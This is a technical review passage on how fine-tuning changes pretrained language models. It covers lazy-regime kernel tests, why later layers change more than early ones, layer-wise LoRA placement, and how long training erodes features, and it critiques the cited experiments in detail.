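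Some evidence suggests that the starting weights matter. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine versions of a billion-parameter language model, pretrained with three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero. Each version was fine-tuned on six sets of worked reasoning problems. At every learning rate, the versions with stronger weight decay did better after fine-tuning, and the version that did best in pretraining was not always the best afterwards. This agrees with the idea that smaller weights leave more room for learning, but weight decay affects a network in many other ways, and the comparison does not show whether the better models reused old features or built new ones.

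*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to placing language models relative to the lazy regime. Using published models and their base models, Nguyen and colleagues tested how well the lazy regime's linear approximation reproduces the fine-tuned model's predictions. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions agree exactly. Kernel tests on language models address the same question, and *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes one on Llama-3-8B.

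For four models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, the divergence was between 0.04 and 0.125. For two models trained on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), it was 12.7 and 17.9, so the linear approximation failed completely. One model of each kind started from Qwen3-8B-Base, and the divergence was 0.042 after reinforcement learning and 17.9 after supervised fine-tuning. The same starting weights can evidently lead to either result. But the two models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

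Nguyen and colleagues also observed a model moving away from the lazy regime. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on only the mathematics problems that were hard for it. After 512 steps, it could solve 69.9% of a set of olympiad problems at least once in 128 attempts, up from 68.8%. Training on easy problems instead reduced the share to 66.4%. When they continued training on the hard problems up to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to fail. The model solved more and more of the problems that the base model had never solved, but became worse at easier ones.

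The third view would predict this, since a task that the old features suit poorly should eventually push a model out of the lazy regime. But the test only distinguishes lazy from rich training. It doesn't show how much the difficulty of learning a feature depends on pretraining, or whether the model relies on a few old features or many. A small divergence also doesn't show which layers changed, because lazy training can alter early layers too.

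## Why later layers change more than early ones

Fine-tuning usually changes a language model's activations more near the output than near the input, as Merchant and colleagues found with BERT. On the recombination view, this happens because a new task can reuse the early features. But training could produce the same pattern for reasons unrelated to what the task needs. Gradient descent computes its updates backwards from the output, so the early layers may receive smaller ones. A later layer's activations also reflect changes in every layer before it, not only its own.

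### The pattern across 240 runs

Billa ran the broadest test of the pattern so far, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Thirteen are transformers, and the other two, Mamba and RWKV, update a running memory instead of using attention. Some runs continued pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word or fills in hidden words. Others used a contrastive objective such as SimCSE, which trains a model to give a sentence nearly the same vector on two noisy passes and to give different sentences different vectors. All the training text came from Wikipedia, and none of the runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

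To measure the change, the study ran 290 short inputs through each model before and after fine-tuning, and compared the activations at seven depths, from 10% of the way up to the last layer. It then fitted a straight line to the seven distances:

Δ(d) = α·d + β,

where d is the depth and Δ the Procrustes distance. A positive slope α means that the change grows towards the output. When BERT trained further on hidden words, for example, the distance rose from 0.066 at the lowest depth to 0.330 at the top, which gives a slope of 0.265.

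The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs, which covered nine of the models, each trained in five ways. Of these runs, 38 froze the bottom half of the network, which makes a positive slope very likely, and another 38 used lower learning rates for the early layers. The other 114 did neither, and only one of them had a negative slope (−0.03). Slopes were also positive in all 12 tests on the six larger models, although the models above 2 billion parameters were trained with LoRA.

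The slope can be positive even if the change doesn't rise steadily with depth. In Pythia-160M trained with SimCSE, the distance was 0.13 at the lowest depth, 1.18 at 40% depth and 0.57 at the top. The slope was still 0.418 because the lowest layers had changed so little.

Models also differed in how much of the change appeared in the last layer. Billa added up the change in CKA over the seven depths and calculated the last layer's share. It was 37 to 57% in the three BERT-type models, 47% in Pythia, 56% in CodeGen, 57% in RWKV and 69% in Mamba, but 98% in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT. The last two figures depend on the measure. For OPT's next-word training, the same calculation with Procrustes distances gives 56%. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it can miss changes in other directions. These shares also don't measure how much each layer contributed, since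 a change low in the network can reappear at every depth above it.

### Gradient size and learning rates

The simplest mechanical explanation is that gradients shrink on their way down. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes them, passes the gradient g from layer l to the layer below by

g(l−1) = Jᵀ·g(l),

where the matrix J describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. If every J shrinks the vectors it multiplies, the lowest layers receive the smallest gradients. *LAARA* (2026), which proposes giving LoRA updates a different rank in each layer, presents this as a lemma. It limits the size of J by a product of two constants, one for the steepness of the activation function and one for the size of the weights. But such a limit guarantees shrinking only if the product is at most 1. In a transformer, moreover, each layer adds its result to its input, so J is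 the identity matrix plus another term. The identity part passes the gradient down at full strength.

How gradient size varies across layers depends on where a transformer normalises its activations. BERT follows the original design, which normalises after each addition to the residual stream. GPT-2 and most later language models instead normalise the input to each attention or MLP step. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) reports that at the start of training, gradients grow with the layer number in the original design but are almost level in the newer one. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) found in *NormFormer* that early layers in the newer design receive significantly larger gradients than later ones. On this evidence, the gradient-size explanation would predict that GPT-2's early layers change most, but GPT-2 has one of the steepest increases in change from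 early to later layers. Both papers' measurements come from early in pretraining, though, and the gradients in a trained model could differ.

Gradient sizes measured during fine-tuning don't increase steadily towards the output either. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) averaged them over fine-tuning and found high values in layers 2, 17 to 22 and 29 to 32 of Mistral-7B, and mainly in the middle and bottom layers of Qwen2.5-14B. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) found that in pretrained image models, before fine-tuning, gradients were largest relative to the size of the weights in the embedding layer at the input.

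Even if early layers did receive smaller gradients, their weights would not necessarily change less. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which Billa used in every run. Adam changes each weight by about

η·m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of the gradient, v a running average of its square, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the gradients in a layer become 100 times smaller, m and √v both shrink by the same factor and the step stays the same, unless the gradients are so small that ε matters. The consistency of the gradient has more effect. If it keeps pointing the same way, m is about as large as √v and the weight moves by about η. If it keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight barely moves. Early layers might therefore change less because their gradients are noisier.

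Lower learning rates for early layers could also, by themselves, make those layers change less. The study's default setting multiplied the rate by 0.95 for each layer further down, so the bottom layer trained at about 57% of the top layer's rate in a 12-layer model and about 31% in a 24-layer model. The study also ran every combination with one rate for all layers, and fitting the same line to those published profiles gives very similar slopes in most cases. The table below includes these slopes. The clear exception is CodeGen with SimCSE, where the slope falls from 0.397 to about 0.154, so more than half of the original slope came from the lower rates for early layers.

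### Equal steps in every layer

Billa then tested directly whether the slope depends on some layers taking bigger steps than others. After each AdamW step, the equal-step control rescales the update ΔW of every layer:

ΔW′ = τ · (‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) · ΔW, with τ = 0.001.

Each layer then moves by 0.1% of the size of its own weights, in the direction of its AdamW update. This removes differences in step size caused by the gradients, the learning rates or the size of the weights. If unequal steps fully explained the slope, it should disappear.

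| Model and objective | Lower rates for early layers | Same rate for all layers | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, hidden words | 0.265 | 0.257 | 0.238 |
| BERT, SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.668 |
| GPT-2, next word | 0.513 | 0.523 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2, SimCSE | 0.849 | 0.809 | −0.006 |
| OPT-125M, next word | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.296 |
| OPT-125M, SimCSE | 0.332 | 0.312 | −0.233 |
| Pythia-160M, next word | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.000 |
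| Pythia-160M, SimCSE | 0.418 | 0.365 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M, next word | 0.272 | 0.267 | 0.160 |
| CodeGen-350M, SimCSE | 0.397 | 0.154 | −0.146 |

On word prediction, the slope hardly changed in BERT, became steeper in GPT-2 and OPT, weakened in CodeGen and vanished in Pythia. Billa connects these differences to layer design. In BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. In Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the MLP read the same vector in parallel. With equal steps, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective for the sequential design, but in only 2 of 8 for the parallel design, not counting one slope of 0.018.

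This distinction reversed in larger models. With the same number of training steps on next-word prediction, the slope rose from 0.000 in Pythia-160M to 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, while in OPT it fell from 0.296 at 125 million parameters to 0.099 at 1.3 billion. The parallel design therefore had the steeper slope at the larger size. The paper calls the earlier contrast "a snapshot, not a fixed property". Two sizes in each family are too few to show whether the reversal is a trend.

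Pythia-160M's slope of zero is also misleading, because the change was not spread evenly. The distance was 0.37 at the lowest depth, 0.96 at 40% of the way up and 0.48 at the top, and a straight line fitted to this rise and fall is flat. Equal steps moved the largest change to the middle of the network.

The negative slopes for SimCSE are weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. Billa suggests that in models that read from left to right, this objective sends almost no gradient to the early layers, and that the control enlarges this tiny, mostly noisy gradient into full-sized steps. In OPT, the distance at the lowest depth was 0.009 in the default run and 1.19 with equal steps, out of a maximum of about 1.41. The control had largely scrambled a layer that SimCSE normally barely changes. The original slope clearly depended on unequal steps here, but the new profile is mostly a product of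 the control.

The comparison has weaknesses in the other cases too. τ was meant to produce about the same overall change as ordinary training, but most layers moved much further. BERT's lowest measured layer moved 0.29 on hidden words after one pass through the data in the equal-step run, but only 0.09 after three passes in the ordinary run, which used a single learning rate.

Layers that take equal steps can still end up at different distances from where they started. The runs at 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters took 15,625 steps. If a layer's steps pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, and the layer would end up about 0.001·√15,625, or 12.5% of its weight norm, from its starting point. Steps that kept pointing the same way would take it many times further. An upper layer with a consistent gradient could therefore change more than an early layer with a noisy one.

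### Changes that travel upwards

The equal-step control also doesn't account for the effect of earlier layers on later ones. A change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, so the activations near the output could change most even if the weights changed equally in every layer.

Older theory gives reasons to expect this. According to *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a disturbance at one layer grows exponentially with the number of layers still above it. In a test on an image network, adding noise to the weights of a single layer reduced accuracy more when the layer was lower down. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) shows that a product over the layers limits the relative change in a network's output. In a simplified form, if each layer changes by a fraction r, the limit after L layers is

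(1 + r)ᴸ − 1.

With r = 1%, this upper limit is 12.7% after 12 layers and 27% after 24. But the actual change may be well below it, and that theorem covers networks without a residual stream.

In a residual stream, the change from fine-tuning doesn't necessarily grow with depth as a share of the stream's length. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, and fine-tuning alters each vector by 0.1. After k layers, the stream has length √k. If the alterations point in unrelated directions, they move the stream by 0.1·√k, which is 10% of its length at every depth. If they all point the same way, they move it by 0.1·k, which is 10% of its length after one layer and 35% after twelve. Later layers also respond to their altered inputs, and can amplify the change or cancel it.

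The runs with a frozen bottom half show this happening in real models. The weights of the frozen layers could not change, but their activations did, presumably because the token vectors below them were still training. In BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words, the distance grew from 0.058 to 0.090 between 10% and 40% of the way up, all within frozen layers. So BERT's lower layers amplify a change from below, which is enough to explain some of its slope. Over the same stretch, the distance shrank in two models trained to predict the next word, from 0.092 to 0.071 in Pythia-160M and from 0.091 to 0.016 in GPT-2, so the change near their outputs must have another source.

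The control therefore rules out unequal step size as the only cause of the slope in BERT, GPT-2 and OPT. It doesn't distinguish between the remaining explanations, which are changes carried up from lower layers, more consistent gradients in the upper layers, and a real need for those layers to adapt. Billa describes a slope that remains under this control as "intrinsic" structure, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. Billa acknowledges that the same relative change in weights can affect the output more in some layers than in others, and that equalising this effect would require a more computationally demanding control.

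### What the output has to become

Other evidence suggests that the upper layers are particularly prone to change because they prepare the output. Before any fine-tuning, Billa estimated how far each objective was from pretraining by comparing the gradients that the two would send into the last layer. More distant objectives tended to produce steeper slopes in eight of the nine models, and in all nine with a second measure of distance.

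In BERT, the amount of change rose most steeply from early to later layers when the model was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows another. On this text, its pretrained output layer predicted "yes" for 88% of the pairs, although only half were consecutive. Almost every example therefore pushed the model in the same direction, and the correction was concentrated near the output. The early layers may already have had the features the task needed.

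*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found something similar in a robot-control model built on Llama 2. Two fine-tuned versions, one producing actions as discrete tokens and the other as continuous values, differed mainly in the final third of the network. Four models that all used continuous values but had trained on different sets of tasks were much more alike, with similarity scores of 0.973 to 0.992 in the top layer and at least 0.998 in the middle. The output format had changed the upper layers more than the choice of tasks did.

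Sometimes, though, the largest change is further from the output. Turkoglu and colleagues found most of the weight change in the early and middle layers of satellite models. In *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026), a version of Llama 3.2 Vision learned to estimate floodwater depth from photographs. The original and fine-tuned models differed most at layer 17 of 40, where their CKA similarity was lowest, at 0.395. Probes predicted water depth best from later layers, 23 to 38. The layers that changed most may have supplied something these later layers needed, but the comparison can't confirm this.

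### Where training helps

The layer whose activations change most is not necessarily the best one to train. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied which layers change most and which are best to train, using Mistral-7B and OLMo2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They first compared the published base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. In OLMo2-32B, the CKA similarity between the two versions' activations stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average activation barely changed through most of the network but shifted sharply in the last five layers.

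Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models themselves and measured how far the attention weights moved. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last. They suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels back toward the early layers, but the evidence on gradients and Adam makes this doubtful as a general explanation. They also measured absolute distance, which is larger for a layer with larger weights even if the relative change is the same.

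They tested which layers mattered for performance by swapping blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. For OLMo2-13B on MMLU, a test made of multiple-choice exam questions, swapping the first 20% of layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last 20% lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. These effects are too small to support a strong conclusion, since 0.003 is only about 42 answers even on the full test of 14,042 questions. A swapped block also receives activations from layers it did not train with, so a drop in accuracy can come from a poor fit between neighbouring layers, as in the image networks of Yosinski and colleagues.

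The training experiment gave larger differences. Zhao and colleagues divided the layers into five equal segments and applied LoRA to only some of them, keeping the number of trained parameters roughly constant. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% when they trained only the second segment, compared with 28% for standard LoRA in every layer. The 13-billion-parameter model did best with the middle three segments (30% against 27%), and the 32-billion-parameter model with the second and third (32% against 29%). Training only the top segment of the smallest model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

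The same contrast appeared when OLMo2-13B was divided more finely, into ten segments, and tested on recognising toxic statements. Training only the first segment gave 45.0% accuracy, and training only the fifth gave 47.7%. Accuracy was lowest, at 38.2%, when only the last segment was trained, even though activations normally change most there.

Training a middle layer changes the activations of all the layers above it, so an adaptation made in the middle can appear near the output. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) reports such an effect in robot-control models, where training one layer also shifted the attention patterns of frozen layers.

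But the results don't establish that middle layers are generally best. The winning segments differed between models, and picking the best of several configurations tends to exaggerate its advantage. If the researchers used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's 9.5-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but 3-point gaps are less certain. The learning rate and other settings may also suit updates concentrated in a few layers better than updates spread across many. It is also unclear where the 7-billion-parameter model's best segment lies. The paper calls it "upper-middle", but its numbering suggests the second fifth from the input, which would be fairly early in the network. Finally, the CKA figures come from published models trained to follow instructions, while the accuracy figures come from separate LoRA runs, so the two don't describe the same adaptation.

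In experiments on other tasks, training other layers worked well. For translation, *LLaMAX2* (2025) got the best results by training the bottom four layers and fifteen near the top, leaving out much of the middle. In the robot-control study, training a single layer matched full fine-tuning, and the layers that worked were in the upper part of the module that produces the actions. Lee, Chen and colleagues found that training the first block worked best for corrupted photographs.

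Billa also tested whether the depth profile can help engineers choose which layers to train. In BERT, placing LoRA in the layers that had changed most gave a loss of 2.440 on hidden words, worse than placing it in random layers (2.305) or spreading the same number of parameters over every layer (2.257). In Mamba, where the change is more concentrated, placement based on the profile beat random placement in five of six comparisons, but spreading the parameters over every layer usually did better still. Billa also unfroze BERT from the top down. When BERT was trained to predict hidden words, training the top six layers was enough to come within 5% of full fine-tuning's loss. SimCSE needed all twelve, even though its slope was about twice as steep. SimCSE's losses were very small, which makes 5% a strict standard, but a steep profile evidently doesn't mean the lower layers can stay frozen.

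Another way to find the important layers is to look for the components that a fine-tuned model relies on. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every weight of four models to classify sentiment, answer questions or translate. For each connection between components, they then estimated how much the answer would change if the connection carried the signal from a corrupted input. The 400 most important connections were concentrated in a few layers. Replacing their signals lowered performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections.

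Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, but the amount of change was only weakly related to how important the connections were. We would expect this if fine-tuning recombined existing features and the model relied mainly on components it had before fine-tuning. The test cannot confirm that explanation, because it measures how important a component is after fine-tuning, not whether fine-tuning made it important.

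A more direct way to test whether the parts that change most are important is to freeze them. In *TopoTuner*, Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and ranked their attention matrices by how much the arrangement of their rows had changed. On new tasks, they froze the MLPs and some of the attention matrices. Freezing the matrices that had changed most worked better than freezing those that had changed least, and it beat LoRA in seven of nine comparisons. Several of the margins were small, such as 95.99% against 95.75% on sentiment, but in all three models other matrices could evidently make up for the frozen ones. The remaining matrices changed more when the most-changed ones were frozen.

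## Whether small steps protect early features

A supporter of the recombination view can accept that gradient descent is able to change any layer and still expect it to leave existing features mostly alone. Fine-tuning usually takes a fairly small number of small steps from weights that already do fairly well on the task, so the quickest way to lower the error is often to use existing features. If this argument is right, reuse is a by-product of these conditions and should become less common with larger steps, longer training or a worse starting point.

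### A kernel test

In the lazy regime, where a model's features are the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; w0), two inputs are similar if their gradients point the same way, because a step that raises the output on one then also raises it on the other. The dot product of the two gradients measures this similarity and is an example of a kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w0)·∇f(x′; w0).

Researchers can compute the kernel from the base model alone, then predict the answer for a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. If fine-tuning is lazy, these predictions should be about as accurate as the fine-tuned model's.

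Malladi, Wettig and colleagues ran this test in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023), using RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT with about 125 million parameters. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and turned each task into filling in a blank, which the model had learned to do in pretraining. For film reviews, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". This method, called prompt-based fine-tuning, keeps the pretrained readout instead of adding a new one.

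The kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning on 10 of the 14 tasks. The table shows accuracies on five tasks for models trained with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent.

| Task | Where the blank goes | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | After the review and "It was" | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Is a sentence subjective? (Subj) | After the sentence and "This is" | 92.9% | 91.4% |
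| What type of question is this? (TREC) | Before a colon and the question | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | Between the two sentences | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| The same, on more varied text (MNLI) | Between the two sentences | 68.7% | 60.4% |

A good kernel score only shows that the pretrained model's gradients are sufficient for the task, and fine-tuning could still have worked another way. Malladi and colleagues therefore also checked whether the linear approximation gave at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed all the tests.

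The thresholds were generous, as the researchers acknowledge by urging readers to look at the underlying numbers. The kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed, on average, by less than 200% of their original size. On the subjectivity task with 64 examples per class, the average change was 104%, which still passed. Nearly every task passed this part of the test, so most of the difference between tasks came from the other two parts.

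Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to unnatural prompts. A lone colon gives the model little indication that it should name a type of question. Putting "Maybe" between two sentences makes them ungrammatical. In an opinion-polarity task, many examples were only one or two words long, so adding "It was great" didn't produce natural text either.

Results with a different prompt support this explanation. With 16 film reviews per class, fine-tuning scored 89.0% with the original prompt and 88.1% with one that added only the blank. The same change lowered the kernel's accuracy from 88.3% to 78.3%. Fine-tuning could evidently make up for a poor prompt, but apparently only by leaving the lazy regime.

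The learning rate also mattered. The kernel did well at sorting news articles by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam on that task was not lazy. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that gave the best accuracy. They suggest that a very small rate could also have solved the task, but that a larger rate and more complex training gave a better solution. Engineers who tune the learning rate for accuracy may therefore move a model out of the lazy regime unintentionally.

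### Why a good prompt keeps the error small

Malladi and colleagues explain the effect of prompts by the size of the error signal, χ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. The size of χ is 0.1 if the model already gives the right word a probability of 90%, and 0.5 if it is choosing between two words and gives them equal probability.

They illustrate the argument with a three-layer linear network, f(x) = Vᵀ·W·U·x, in which V stays fixed. One step of gradient descent changes W by ΔW and U by ΔU, both in proportion to χ. The output then changes by

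VᵀΔW·U·x + VᵀW·ΔU·x + VᵀΔW·ΔU·x.

The first two terms are proportional to χ and are exactly what the linear approximation predicts. The third multiplies the two changes together, so it is proportional to χ². It represents the upper layer adapting to the change in the lower one.

Suppose every matrix is the number 1, the input is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. With χ = 1, W and U both fall to 0.9 and the output falls by 0.19. The linear terms predict a fall of 0.20, so the third term is 5% of their size. With χ = 0.1, the third term is only 0.5% of their size. In pretraining χ is large, so the layers adapt to each other and the features change, but in fine-tuning with a good prompt χ is small from the start.

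Malladi and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks, including transformers. The proof assumes that χ shrinks to zero as the network gets wider, so an infinitely wide model would solve the task perfectly before any fine-tuning. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it leaves almost nothing to learn. The result applies to tasks that the base model can nearly do already, where everyone would expect reuse anyway.

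The assumption is also hard to confirm in real models. When Malladi and colleagues compared RoBERTa-base with the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks, the average χ fell on four, stayed the same on two (including SST-2 film reviews, at 0.32) and rose on three. Even when the pretrained model already does well on a task, fine-tuning may not be lazy. Before fine-tuning, the model did much better than chance on SNLI and MNLI, where the kernel failed, but close to chance on two related tasks where the kernel often did well. The researchers call this "a deeper mystery" about such tasks.

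### Small changes and low-rank changes

An engineer can also keep a model near its base weights directly, by penalizing its distance from them. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA. They measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linear approximation.

On judging whether sentences are grammatical, a moderate penalty reduced the distance to the starting weights from 0.96 to 0.35 and the divergence from 0.21 to 0.14, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. On film reviews, a weaker penalty left the model about five times closer to its starting weights, reducing the distance from 2.52 to 0.52, but the model did not become noticeably more linear, as the divergence was 0.540 before and 0.545 after. Only the strongest penalty lowered the divergence substantially, to 0.32, and it also reduced accuracy from 91.6%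 to 89.3%.

LoRA limits the rank of an update, which limits how many directions the update can affect but not whether those directions are new. A low-rank update can therefore do more than recombine old features. In the small network, the first layer outputs x1 and x2. Changing one weight so that x3 also affects the output is a change of rank one, the lowest possible, while doubling both outputs is a change of rank two that adds no information. TinyLoRA could not make the first change, because it only mixes directions that a matrix already uses.

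Malladi and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. With 64 examples per class, the two were within about one percentage point of each other on all six tasks tested. With 16 examples, the largest gap was five points (57.1% against 62.1%), on judging whether a passage answers a question. They explain the similarity by proving that if full fine-tuning is lazy and LoRA's rank is high enough, LoRA has nearly the same kernel, because its random starting matrix roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Under those conditions, LoRA uses the old gradients in much the same way as full fine-tuning, so it relies on recombination about as much.

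The guarantee is loose, though. With 32 training examples, the inequality behind the proof requires a rank of about 360 to ensure, with 95% probability, that no kernel entry changes by more than half the maximum possible size of an entry. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used a rank of 8. Their measured accuracies are therefore better evidence than the theorem, but they come from small classification tasks. The theorem does not apply where fine-tuning isn't lazy, and the two methods may then find different solutions.

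### Fast changes in output, slow changes in features

The kernel tests stop soon after a model has learned its task. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the features for much longer in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose hidden structure they knew.

Each sequence in this language starts from a single symbol. Rules replace every symbol with two others, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 tokens. Each level has 24 possible symbols, and in the main experiment, any of six interchangeable pairs could replace a given symbol. To predict the next token well, a model has to work out the hidden symbols behind the earlier tokens, so it needs these symbols as features.

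Luo and colleagues pretrained a four-layer transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. They then fine-tuned it for up to ten million steps on sequences that used only three of the six expansions of each symbol. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules, so the model only had to stop producing the deleted expansions. The experiment tested whether it would also lose the ability to understand them.

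They measured what the model produced by counting how often the sequences it generated used deleted rules. They measured what it understood by replacing part of a sequence with a deleted expansion of the same hidden symbol and comparing the final-layer activations before and after. If the activations stay nearly the same, the model still treats the two expansions as equivalent. They also trained a linear probe to read the hidden symbol from sequences made with permitted rules, then tested it on sequences that used a deleted rule.

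The share of deleted rules in the generated sequences fell quickly from half to almost zero. The activations hardly changed during this time, and the model could still use deleted rules that appeared in earlier tokens to predict a permitted continuation. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

This supports the recombination view for the first phase, as does the speed of change at different levels of the grammar. With three permitted rules, suppressing the deleted rules at each level took about 1.7 times as long as at the level below. In pretraining, with six rules, learning each upper level took about six times as long as learning the level below. Luo and colleagues think fine-tuning was faster because the model did not have to reconstruct the hierarchy.

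The first phase was not completely lazy, however. A linear approximation of the model, trained on the same data, dropped the deleted lowest-level rules at the same time as the real model but took longer to drop the higher-level ones. Although the old features were still intact, the network must have changed how it used them in a way that the linear approximation missed.

### Why features drift

Luo and colleagues suspected that the late loss of features came from noise. Each step uses a different random batch of sequences, so the gradient fluctuates even when the model has nothing more to learn. Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate η, so the distance a weight moves in t steps is about

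- η·t if the gradient keeps pointing the same way
- η·√t if its direction is random.

At learning rate η, moving a distance D takes D/η steps with a steady gradient but (D/η)² steps with a random one, a difference that also complicated the equal-step control. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make the change in output take 10 times as many steps, and the loss of features 100 times as many. The results at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, fit this prediction well.

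Small steps protect features by reducing random drift. If an engineer cuts the learning rate to a tenth and trains ten times as long, the output changes by the same amount, but the random drift is √10/10, or about 32%, of what it would have been. This protection requires ten times as much training, and stopping soon after the output has changed would also protect the features.

To test whether the model was losing features as a delayed effect of continued suppression, the researchers changed the training loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already about 3,000 times less probable than the most likely one. The model then stopped suppressing the deleted rules any further, but it lost the features at the same rate as before, which rules out that explanation.

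Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, can speed up the loss of early features. It moves the weights away from their pretrained values over about 1/(η·λ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, this is 100,000 steps. If noise alone would take longer than this to erase the features, weight decay makes them disappear sooner. A pull towards the pretrained weights has the opposite effect. A strong enough pull kept the probe's accuracy close to 100% for the whole run, while a weak one only delayed the loss of the features. Neither kind of pull slowed the initial change in output, which evidently requires only a small movement of the weights.

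The late change is erosion, so it does not support the view that fine-tuning rebuilds lower-level features. The average gradient did not favour the new activations over the old ones, and the model gained no useful feature from the drift. CKA or Procrustes distance would still detect the change, so a large change in a layer after a long training run may mean only that the layer has lost features the fine-tuning data no longer used.

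The surviving features also made it easier to relearn the deleted rules. When the researchers resumed training on the full language soon after the output had changed, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a model with random starting weights learned them. After the features had eroded, only the top level still had this advantage. This test used a single run. Relearning also began to slow before the probe's accuracy fell, because the model had kept lowering the probabilities it gave the deleted rules, and this took time to reverse.

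### From English and French to English alone

To test the pattern on real text, Luo and colleagues pretrained an eight-layer transformer with about 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched randomly between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English only. French almost disappeared from the model's output in fewer than 100 steps.

To see whether the model still represented French, the researchers compared its activations for normal French sentences with its activations for shuffled versions of the same sentences. If the two sets become more alike, the model is losing the ability to tell meaningful French from nonsense. This happened only after about 100 steps. If the researchers returned to bilingual text before then, the model recovered its French immediately, but if they returned later, relearning was much slower. They got similar results when they kept French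 instead of English, and with English and Turkish.

The separation was much smaller than in the artificial language. A hundred steps of this training cover only about 3.3 million tokens, and many fine-tuning runs are longer. The learning-rate test that identified noise as the cause was run on the artificial language, so noise is a less certain explanation for the loss of French. The researchers also fine-tuned two programming models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to follow particular formatting conventions, and found a similar separation only in some cases.

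### When the rules themselves change

Deleting rules never requires a model to learn anything new. In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues kept the same learning rate but replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar with new random ones, leaving the other levels unchanged.

This time, the features changed early. After a short adjustment, the model predicted only about as well as one using only the levels below the altered one, and its activations had become much less sensitive to the hidden symbols above the altered level. It then learned the new structure one level at a time, from the bottom up, which took much longer than the first adjustment. When the researchers replaced the rules for the lowest level, the model had to relearn the entire hierarchy, even though the rules for the upper three levels were still valid.

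This is good evidence that small steps alone don't preserve features. The steps were the same size in both experiments, but the old features survived for a long time when they still suited the data, and the model had to relearn them when they didn't. The activation test used the new rules, though, so it can't show whether the old features had disappeared or the model had only stopped applying them to the new sequences.

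### How a random readout distorts good features

Small steps also fail to protect features if the first gradients point the wrong way, which can happen when an engineer adds a new, random readout to a pretrained model. The main theorem in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) concerns a linear network, f(x) = vᵀ·B·x, where B holds the pretrained features and v is the new readout.

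The gradient changes the feature extractor B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. If the readout v starts out wrong, v and B both change to reduce the error until they work together on the training data. The readout then fits the altered features, but it no longer suits the unchanged features of inputs that point in other directions.

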